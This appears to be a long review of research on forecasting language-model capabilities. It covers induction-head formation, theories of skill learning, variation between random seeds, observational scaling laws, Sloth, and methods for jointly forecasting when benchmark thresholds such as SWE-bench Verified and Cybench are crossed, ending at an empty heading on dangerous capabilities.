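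*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) isolates the circuit in a much simpler setting. It uses 19 quantities to describe training on a minimal task. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head, and the loss falls as they grow. When the researchers removed the other 16, the head still formed, and did so slightly sooner.

A capability can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly through training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in a 100-step window around the jump. A forecaster who looked only at the training data from just before the jump would probably miss the cause.

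### What later work changed

Olsson and colleagues measured "learning from context" by how much a long text helps a model predict the next token, but people often use the phrase to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task. Few of these heads are among the strongest induction heads.

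They disabled attention heads in 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by replacing each head's output with its average. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed active. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

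Induction heads appear much earlier in training than function-vector heads. Some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction is more like a prerequisite for few-shot learning than the last skill it requires, and someone who expected few-shot learning to appear at the same time as induction heads would predict it too early.

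Even the ability to continue a repeated pattern may come after induction heads form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models in the billion-parameter class (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE). Induction heads appeared one or two checkpoints before the ability did. The amount of training multiplies from each of the ten checkpoints to the next, so the delay could be substantial.

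The heads that make up a circuit also change. In each model, of all the heads that were in the circuit when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Researchers who look for shared circuits only in finished models may therefore pick heads that played no part in the original jump.

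### Skills learned in order of frequency

A more general theory comes from Michaud and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that models learn discrete skills, each of them abruptly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, restate the theory in a form that gives dates. If the $n$th most common skill appears in the training data with frequency $p_n$, and frequency falls as a power of $n$, then the time needed to learn it is

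$$t_n\propto\frac{1}{p_n}\propto n^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly frequency falls. Performance on two tasks should jump at the same time if they depend on the same skill, or on different skills that are equally common. The overall loss can still fall smoothly, because it sums many jumps that occur at different times.

Rarer skills are more likely to coincide if we measure the gap between them as a percentage of the training so far. With $\alpha=2$, the tenth skill arrives after 100 units of training and the eleventh after 121, a gap of 21%. The hundredth arrives after 10,000 units and the next after 10,201, a gap of only 2%. On a logarithmic scale, the later pair would look almost simultaneous, even though 201 units of training separate them, compared with 21 for the earlier pair.

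Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived a full learning curve for a set of artificial tasks that Michaud and colleagues had introduced. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. Part of it tells the network which task to do, and the network must then say whether a particular hidden subset of the other digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The strength of skill $k$ after training time $T$, as a share of its final value $S$, is

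$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-c\,p_kT}}$$

The starting strength is $R_k(0)$, and $c$ combines the learning rate and other constants. Each skill follows an S-shaped curve, and a skill that is half as common as another takes twice as long to reach its halfway point. In Nam and colleagues' main experiment, five skills had frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, so in theory the second skill should take 3 times as long as the first to reach its halfway point, and the fifth 13 times as long. After fitting one constant to a network trained on a single skill, they successfully predicted when the five skills would emerge in another small network.

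This forecast of emergence succeeded, but in a setting without interactions between skills, which matter most for predicting which capabilities emerge together. Every input belongs to exactly one task, so progress on one skill doesn't affect the others. It is also hard to count how often a skill such as following a legal argument appears in a trillion words of web text.

### Skills that affect each other

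Liu and colleagues also drop the assumption that skills develop independently. In their Resource model, $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that a network hasn't learned yet, starting at 1 and ending at 0. It changes according to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{\sum_k C_{ik}\,p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $N_0$ represents wasted training effort. The correlation $C_{ik}$ describes whether the parameter changes that improve skill $k$ also improve skill $i$. It is 1 if the two skills need exactly the same changes, 0 if they don't affect each other, and negative if they conflict.

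Suppose one skill makes up 90% of the training signal and another 10%, and that no effort is wasted. The equation gives these initial learning speeds, in units of $\eta$:

| Correlation between the skills | Common skill | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.5 makes the rare skill improve more than five times as fast at first, but it still lags behind the common one. The two rise at the same rate only when the correlation is perfect. With a negative correlation, the rare skill initially gets worse. Correlated skills are a graded version of a shared skill, and they predict correlated growth more readily than simultaneous jumps.

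Learning one skill can also affect when a network learns an unrelated one. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two independent odd-or-even tasks, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network improved at it rapidly only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect and attribute it to the training algorithm, which can let the skill with the strongest learning signal determine almost every parameter change until the network has learned it.

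The Domino effect could easily mislead someone looking for shared skills. If a network happens to learn the first task late, it will also learn the next one late. The learning times would then be correlated across runs even though the tasks have nothing in common except that they compete for the same parameters.

Prerequisites produce a similar sequence. In another experiment, a network learned to tell whether the sum of each of two pairs of digits was odd or even, and to do the same for the sum of all four digits. It began to learn the four-digit task just after it finished learning both pairs. When the researchers used four unrelated digits instead, the network learned that task much later. The shared component therefore helped the network learn the harder task sooner, but still after the easier ones. Two harder tasks that depend on the same component could start to improve together.

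### Combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how much larger a model must be before it can combine skills it already has. They assume that understanding each text requires a random set of skills, and they measure a model's competence at a skill by its success on texts that require that skill.

To simplify their argument, suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and the theory shows that it must therefore be competent at most individual skills. A larger model makes mistakes on 5%. If we join its texts in random pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake. Each pair combines skills from two texts, so the original guarantee now applies to pairs of skills. Under the scaling law they use, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss. The guarantee therefore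 extends to pairs of skills after a tenfold increase, and to groups of four after a hundredfold increase.

This theory predicts that skills and combinations improve within a limited range of scale, but not at the same training step. It doesn't identify which skills are the exceptions, so a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a particular pair of tasks will emerge together. It also depends on the assumption that texts mix skills at random. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained only on single operations on data structures often failed at sequences of the same operations, but their training had never mixed the operations in the way the theory requires.

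### The same ability at different times

All these theories predict a typical time for a skill to emerge, but training runs vary a lot around it. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. They tested four tasks: copying a string, repeating a word fragment seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. They used a single prompt for each task and counted the skill as having emerged when the correct token became the model's most likely answer.

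All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned to copy it earlier on average.

To find what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both and copied attention patterns, the weights that heads give to each token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They first copied one head's pattern at a time to find the 16 that helped most, then copied those 16 together. This restored most of the probability of a correct answer that the earlier checkpoint lacked. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies, much as DINA requires every skill on a list.

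This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the last missing part. It doesn't show that they were the only difficult part, because the earlier checkpoint was usually only 1,000 steps behind and may already have had everything else. Baherwani and colleagues also used the same prompt to choose the heads and to measure their effect, which may exaggerate how well the method works.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why timing varies. When a network had to learn several attention patterns of similar difficulty, the order and timing varied with the random seed. Biasing the network towards the right pattern almost entirely removed the long delay before it learned. Learning a pattern therefore seems to involve a search that depends partly on chance, and longer texts make the search harder.

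Luck also affects whether a model succeeds at all. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. No model below a certain size succeeded. Some succeeded at that size, but most runs kept failing until the models were considerably larger, so the smallest model that succeeds is a poor guide to the size at which success is likely.

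The amount of relevant training data had a similar effect. In the experiment with a partly reset model, most runs never learned the multiple-choice format when such questions made up 5% of the data. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them learned it. The final training losses didn't split this way, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't know which group a run belonged to.

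Success rates for individual tasks don't determine how often two capabilities emerge in the same run. Suppose each emerges in half of all runs. If they are independent, a quarter of runs will have both. If they need the same circuit and nothing else, half will. If they compete for limited space in a small model, which Zhao and colleagues think can happen, there may be no runs with both. Their experiments measured one task at a time, so the results can't distinguish these cases.

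### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

Choosing the tasks in advance means that researchers can only find jumps they thought to look for. Kangaslahti and colleagues start from a model's predictions instead, and group those that improve in similar ways. They divide each change in loss among different directions in which the parameters can move. For example $x$ and parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$, this gives approximately

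$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

For each direction $b$, the first factor is how strongly movement along $b$ affects the loss on $x$, and the second is how far the parameters moved along $b$. The full method also corrects for curvature. A single prediction that needs two skills can then show two breakthroughs, each along a different direction.

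The researchers first tested this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning three-digit addition. Grouping predictions by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the predictions that involved a carry. In the best group, 51% of predictions involved a carry, about what one would expect for most digits without grouping. With the new method, the figure was 97%. More than a third of the groups had breakthroughs after the overall loss had levelled off.

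In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The loss for some groups moved in opposite directions. For example, it fell for phrases that rename a noun while it rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

The method is a promising way to find skills that no expert would think to list. But it assumes that examples whose losses change at similar times in the same direction probably share a skill, which a study of co-emergence needs to test. Kangaslahti and colleagues could check the groups against known carries in the addition experiment, but on Wikipedia they had to interpret the groups after seeing them. Anyone using such groups in a skill table should therefore find them in one set of runs and test them in another.

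### A test within each seed

Random timing makes forecasting harder, but it also allows a direct test of whether two tasks depend on the same skill. Suppose task A emerges at step 20,000 with one seed and at step 60,000 with another. If task B needs the same circuit, and the model already has everything else B requires, B should emerge at about the same step as A in each run. If B instead emerges around step 40,000 in both runs, the last skill it needs is different from A's, even though the two tasks emerge at about the same step on average.

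The test also needs a control task C, which emerges at about the same time on average but depends on a different circuit. Without it, we couldn't tell the effect of a shared circuit from the effect of a seed that makes a model learn everything quickly.

| What affects the timing | A and B in the same seed | A and C in the same seed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B wait for one circuit | emerge together | dates unrelated |
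| some seeds learn everything faster | dates correlated | dates correlated |
| the Domino effect | one follows the other | one may follow the other |
| none of these | dates unrelated | dates unrelated |

A simple baseline is to pair task A's date from one seed with task B's date from another. This keeps each task's typical timing but removes anything particular to a run. If A and B coincide no more often within seeds than in these shuffled pairs, knowing that they share a circuit doesn't help predict when they emerge. If they do coincide more often, the comparison with C shows whether the link is specific to A and B.

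It is unclear whether anyone has run this test across different tasks. The closest result comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who compared different prompts for the same copying task in the 410-million-parameter models. In the seven runs where the model could do the task with every prompt, pairs of prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with one or two expected by chance. Yet the model often learned to answer the prompts at different training steps.

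This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which two tasks jump together whenever they share a circuit. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy before it learns when to copy, and that the second step differs between prompts. If so, a skill table for copying would also need an entry for recognising when to copy. But the circuits were only partly the same, with an overlap of 2 to 10 heads depending on the seed. Single prompts are also noisy, because a small change in one competing word's probability can shift the measured date of the jump. Averaging over many prompts per task would give a fairer test.

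A stronger test would change when the shared cause appears and check which tasks models learn earlier or later as a result, as the smeared-key experiment did. Baherwani and colleagues tried something similar by training 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models learned to repeat word fragments earlier, but didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. This suggests that the timing of the two abilities depends on different things, although the experiment used only four seeds.

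The public Pythia checkpoints are the obvious place to start because they cover several seeds at each size, but they are too widely spaced for studying induction heads. Pythia models read about 2 million tokens per step, so a jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would fall between steps 1,250 and 2,500, where there is only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. The checkpoints would be more informative for tasks that emerge later and over a wider stretch of training. To study early jumps, researchers would have to train small models themselves and test them more often, as Baherwani and colleagues did every ten steps in their experiment with artificial sequences.

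Ten seeds is also a small sample. If the emergence dates of two tasks had a correlation of 0.7 across ten runs, the 95% confidence interval would go from about 0.13 to 0.92. Testing many pairs of tasks would help, provided the researchers decide in advance which pairs share a circuit. They would also have to include runs in which one task never emerges, since those runs are some of the clearest evidence that one task can emerge without the other.

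### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those whose capabilities governments and companies want to forecast. Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above 410 million parameters, and Kangaslahti and colleagues none above 40 million. Their method also needs very frequent checkpoints, which would be expensive for a large model. Results can also change with model size. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, but not in the larger ones. A skill table based on the smallest model would therefore have linked few-shot learning to the wrong circuit.

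Induction heads themselves are of little use for predicting the next frontier model's capabilities. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that they form very early in models of any size, as long as the model has at least two layers and multiple heads. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed after only 1–2% of training. Since every large model acquires them so early, they can't be the last skill needed for a capability that today's best models still lack.

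Randomness between seeds may carry over better to larger models, but probably only for tasks near the limit of what a model can learn. The copying results suggest that larger models learn simple abilities so reliably that the seed hardly matters. On a much harder task, a frontier model's success could still depend on the seed, as a 31-million-parameter model's does on copying. Nobody has shown this directly, because training a frontier model many times with different seeds would be too expensive.

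A forecast for a single frontier run should therefore allow for some variation that no skill table could remove. If an ability could emerge anywhere between 20% and 60% of the way through training, forecasters couldn't use its circuit to predict when in that range it will emerge. They might still be able to use the circuit to identify which other abilities to test for as soon as the first one appears.

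## Forecasting which thresholds the next models will cross together

To forecast when new AI models will gain particular skills, researchers usually measure how skills have risen with training compute or over time, extend the trend, and work out what it implies for each task. Several groups have tested such methods on later or larger models and predicted results on single benchmarks fairly well. They don't report the chance that an AI model will cross two thresholds together, although their fitted statistical models contain much of what is needed to calculate it.

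### From fitted skills to a joint forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that two tasks will first pass 50% in the same quarter. With a fitted skill model, the calculation has four steps:

1. Project each skill forward from planned compute or release date, as a range of possible values.
2. Draw one possible future from those ranges, with a value for every skill at every coming release. The draw should include both uncertainty about the trend and the usual differences between individual models.
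3. Convert the skills to task scores with the fitted formula, and note when each task first passes its threshold.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often both thresholds fall in the same quarter.

Within each simulated future, both tasks must use the same skill values. A forecaster who draws new values for each task is assuming that the tasks are independent, even if the skill table lists skills they share.

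Under DINA, the second step would produce an arrival date for each skill, and a task would emerge when the last skill it requires arrives. The main published methods use compensatory formulas instead, so their scores rise smoothly as skills improve.

### Why two separate forecasts don't give a joint one

Suppose each of two tasks has a 50% chance of passing its threshold in the next release. The chance that both do could be anything from 0% to 50%. If the forecast errors are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, it is

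$$P(\text{both})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% if the errors are independent and about 40% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

The correlation in this formula is between forecast errors, not benchmark scores. It measures whether a model that does better than forecast on one task also tends to do so on the other. Two benchmarks can have highly correlated scores just because both rise every year, but the forecast already includes that rise. The errors can also be more correlated than the scores, for example if an unforeseen training method improves performance on both tasks.

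Removing the trend from past scores, as Krakauer did, comes closer but still doesn't give true forecast errors, because the trend line was fitted to later models as well as earlier ones. To estimate the correlation properly, a forecaster would pick a past date, forecast the next release's scores on both benchmarks using only the data available then, record both errors, and repeat this for other dates. Few benchmarks last long enough for many rounds. If ten rounds gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, and the chance of crossing both thresholds would range from 31% to 45%.

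A skill model is another way to estimate the correlation, because an error in projecting a skill affects every task that uses it. Suppose task A uses skills 1 and 2, B uses 2 and 3, and C uses 3 and 4, all with equal weights. Each task has a 50% chance of passing its threshold, and all the uncertainty comes from the skills.

| Errors in projecting the skills | A and B both pass (one shared skill) | A and C both pass (no shared skill) |
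|---|---|---|
| independent | 33% | 25% |
| correlated at 0.8 | 45% | 42% |

Knowing that A and B share a skill changes the forecast by 8 points in the first row but only about 2 in the second. If most surprises affect all skills at once, even a perfect skill table adds little to the general-factor baseline.

Correlated errors don't always make co-emergence more likely, either. Suppose each task's emergence date is uncertain by six months (one standard deviation). The chance that the two dates fall within three months of each other is then:

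| Gap between the central dates | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | 57% |
| three months | 26% | 44% |
| nine months | 16% | 6% |

If the forecast errors for two tasks are highly correlated, both tasks arrive early or both arrive late, so the gap between them stays close to the forecast gap. Tasks with central dates far apart are therefore more likely to emerge together if their errors are independent than if they are highly correlated.

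### Projecting skills from compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed that a few components of ordinary benchmark scores can predict performance on other tasks. They used PCA to reduce the scores of 77 base models to three components, which accounted for about 97% of the variance. For model $m$ in family $f$, they then fitted

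$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \text{score}_m\approx\sigma(\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha)$$

Here $S_m$ is the model's position on the components and $C_m$ is its training compute. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the second equation is the same for all.

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 models above that limit. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to lower the limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the smaller models were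 already nearly perfect. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with similar success.

This is good evidence that a rise that looks sudden can be predictable. But the test started from each new model's scores on simpler benchmarks, so the model already had to exist. The method can suggest which harder tasks a new model will manage before anyone tests it on them, but predicting when a future model will gain those capabilities also requires the first equation. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) applies a one-factor version of the approach, using only the first component, to 35 base models.

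Sloth is designed for models that nobody has trained yet. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, project each skill from the number of parameters $s$ and the number of training tokens $t$:

$$\theta_{ik}=\alpha_{ik}+\beta_{k1}\log s+\beta_{k2}\log t+\beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t$$

The slopes $\beta$ are the same for every family, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is family $i$'s efficiency at producing skill $k$. A benchmark's score depends on a weighted sum of the skills, with weights that come from the data rather than from a skill table.

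Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by withholding all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicting the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that gave every benchmark its own skill. They also withheld Llama 3 70B and predicted reasonably well how it would perform on coding and on a test of emotional intelligence.

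The three skills were named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens. If that is right, training a small model for longer should bring forward knowledge tasks more than reasoning tasks. Whether two tasks emerge together could therefore depend on how a developer divides the same amount of compute between parameters and tokens. The names are subjective, though, and in a fit with two skills instead of three, instruction following was mixed in with the others.

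Sloth's main source of error probably also causes correlated errors across benchmarks. If a family's smallest model happens to be unusually good at reasoning, Sloth will overestimate the family's efficiency and predict too high a score on every reasoning benchmark. A joint forecast needs to account for this dependence. Maia Polo and colleagues report average errors for each benchmark, which don't show how often errors on two benchmarks go in the same direction.

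### What larger and newer tests add

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using the 98th percentile of scores among models tuned after pretraining. With 10²⁴ operations, for example, the estimate is 83% on IFEval and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

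They fitted these curves to one period, usually three months, and tested them on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute, so including compute reduced the error by only 1.4 points. The results show that the relationship is fairly stable over a few months, but the tests covered only the range of compute already seen, so they don't show whether it extends to much larger models.

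Mathematics was the main exception. Between the beginning and end of the data, the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could attain rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed nearly all of the rise in mathematics.

Attainable scores on different benchmarks can't simply be combined, because the models that reach 83% on IFEval may not be the ones that reach 54% on MATH. If the top 2% on each benchmark were independent groups, only one model in 2,500 would be in both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also found that only the first principal component clearly rises with compute. Compute may therefore predict general progress well but be a poor guide to which specific skill comes next.

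*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on other models' checkpoints to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens, rather than choosing a formula to fit. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, and the method also worked on model families it hadn't been trained on. It seems particularly suitable for forecasting emergence within a training run, but a low average error doesn't guarantee that it will accurately predict when accuracy will rise on the few tasks that improve sharply.

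Forecasting is harder for a task on which every existing model scores zero, because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints containing varying amounts of the help they would need to answer a question. It then fits one curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and hints, so that small models' results with hints help predict larger models' results without them. The risk in using this method to forecast co-emergence is that a hint may supply the skill that models would have acquired last.

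### Projecting from release dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Two predicted a score directly from compute, which developers often don't disclose, or from release date, which is public. The other four first predicted a general measure, then used it to predict the benchmark score. This measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of answers.

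The comparison used 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method was fitted to earlier models and tested on the next group. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method using release date and the first component performed best, but the ranking is uncertain because few models define the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their actual forecasts because these were available for almost all leading models.

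They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, among other tests. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. They therefore made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best available ones. The second can now be compared with what happened:

| Forecast for the best scaffolds | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome |
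|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, January 2026 | 87% | – | about 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | by April 2026 |
| Cybench score, January 2026 | 66% | – | up to 89% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February to April 2026 |

The SWE-bench forecast was good. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, lists a best score of 80.9% in November 2025, from Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* gives almost the same figure for the leading models a few months later. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table from April 2026, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. The forecast was about six points too high for January but only about a month off on when scores would reach 90%.

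Cybench scores rose faster than forecast. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 89% of the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solve them all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is from February, before the forecast's 95% interval began. But AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as success within 30 attempts. If so, the clearest evidence of faster progress is Mythos Preview's result in April. Anthropic also used only 35 of the 40 challenges. Solving all 35 is 87.5% of the full set, so a model would need to solve one of the other five to reach 90%. The test set-up may matter even more, since TakeOverBench lists a best score of 55% for models released up to September 2025.

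The central forecast dates for the two thresholds were nine months apart, but models crossed them within about two months of each other. This is only one pair, and models were early in crossing the Cybench threshold but not the SWE-bench one, so it doesn't show that the tasks depend on the same last-acquired skill.

Both forecasts for simple scaffolds were too late. They predicted that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench in January 2028 and on Cybench in June 2027. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a model at 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately basic scaffold. If Anthropic's Cybench set-up also counts as simple, models crossed both thresholds more than a year earlier than forecast. A likely cause of both errors is the rise of models trained to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for this.

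They could have produced a joint forecast with little extra work, since they had already resampled their data 10,000 times to estimate how uncertain each date was. If they had used the same resampled Elo trend for both benchmarks each time, they could have counted how often the two dates fell close together. They would also have needed to add the variation between individual models, and the forecast would still have relied on a single factor, the Elo rating.

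### Extending a capability index

The simplest one-factor forecast extrapolates a capability index and converts the projected value into an expected score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The same calculation in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived at about that time.

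The later forecast also seems to have been too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* reports a score of 153 for that model, the highest at its release in November 2025. The trend would imply about 167 by early December 2026, or 170 at the top of the interval, but the best score is now 173. This comparison is rough because the index has since been refitted with new models and benchmarks.

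The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the length of task that models can complete, and projected a plateau in the near future. A 20-point rise in the index in about a year doesn't look like a plateau, although the index measures something other than task length.

Even a correct index forecast can leave it unclear which thresholds a model will cross. In the data that Epoch AI publishes with the index, eight models or settings have almost identical scores, between 138.0 and 138.6. Their results on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, range from 36% to 73%. With a threshold of 50%, four of the eight have the capability.

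All four models below the threshold are versions of Claude, and none of those above it are. A forecaster who knew both the index and the developer could therefore have done much better, though this advantage may not last if Anthropic's models catch up in mathematics.

### Scoring a joint forecast

No published study seems to have scored forecasts of which capabilities will emerge together. Researchers have scored predictions for one task at a time, and we can't tell from those scores whether the predictions got the dependence between tasks right.

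A fair comparison would give every method the same probabilities for the single tasks, so that they differ only in how they combine them. It would also score all four possible outcomes, because it is informative when neither threshold is crossed or only one is. For two tasks with a 50% chance each, three methods might forecast:

| Outcome | Independence | One factor | Skill model |
|---|---|---|---|
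| both cross | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| only A crosses | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| only B crosses | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| neither crosses | 25% | 40% | 45% |

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If both thresholds are crossed, the independence forecast scores 0.75, the one-factor forecast 0.54 and the skill model 0.51. If only A crosses, they score 0.75, 1.14 and 1.31, because more confident forecasts score worse when they are wrong.

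If the one-factor forecast is right, its expected advantage over independence reaches twice the standard error after about 30 independent pairs when all four outcomes are scored, and after about 170 when the score covers only whether both thresholds were crossed. If the skill model is right, its expected advantage over the one-factor forecast takes about 140 pairs to reach that level, even with all four outcomes. A skill model could therefore easily appear successful because it beats independence, without evidence that it beats the one-factor forecast.

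Twelve tasks make 66 pairs, but these are rarely independent because one unexpectedly strong model can affect them all. The standard error should therefore come from resampling whole releases or model families. The test also needs pairs of tasks that are similarly difficult but share no skill. A useful skill table should predict less co-emergence for these pairs than a single-factor model does.

Researchers could start with existing results from the Sloth tests. Each leaderboard has six benchmarks, which gives 15 pairs for each model used to test predictions for a family. Using the original predictions, researchers could calculate how errors on the two benchmarks in each pair are related and check whether Sloth's weights predict that relationship. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for single benchmarks. It leaves out one benchmark at a time and compares the squared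 errors of a single index with those of several factors.

### When the past stops being a guide

Improving the scaffold (the software around a model) can raise scores without a new model. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, so whether it crossed a 50% threshold depended on the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that an upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved results significantly. If testers upgrade several agent benchmarks at once, the capabilities they measure can appear to emerge together even though the models haven't changed. A forecast should fix the scaffold in advance or treat its improvement as another uncertain quantity.

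Saturation, where models score near the maximum, removes the data that later forecasts would need. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were excellent subjects for a joint forecast in early 2025, but neither now distinguishes well between the best models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that test questions can leak into training data and that developers can optimise for a benchmark without improving the ability behind it. Either problem could raise scores on two related benchmarks together.

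When a benchmark is saturated, evaluators can look at how models answer as well as whether they are right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has judges compare pairs of transcripts from saturated tests and uses the results to predict performance elsewhere. This worked to some extent, but judges calibrated before the arrival of reasoning models underestimated them, because the change in training had altered how the look of a transcript relates to what a model can do.

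Monitoring can reveal a change in the trend, though not reliably. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But they also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one.

It is even harder to allow for a skill that no model in the data has. Sloth and the method of Ruan and colleagues can only project combinations of abilities that existing benchmarks already measure. If several tasks depend on a new skill, scores on all of them will exceed their forecasts at once when it emerges, but the forecasting model will have treated the errors on those tasks as nearly unrelated. Forecasters can add a small chance of such a shared jump to each simulated future. But they would have to choose its probability, and the tasks it affects, largely by judgement, because the arrival of reasoning models is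 the only clear example in most of these data.

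## Whether dangerous capabilities rise with general ability

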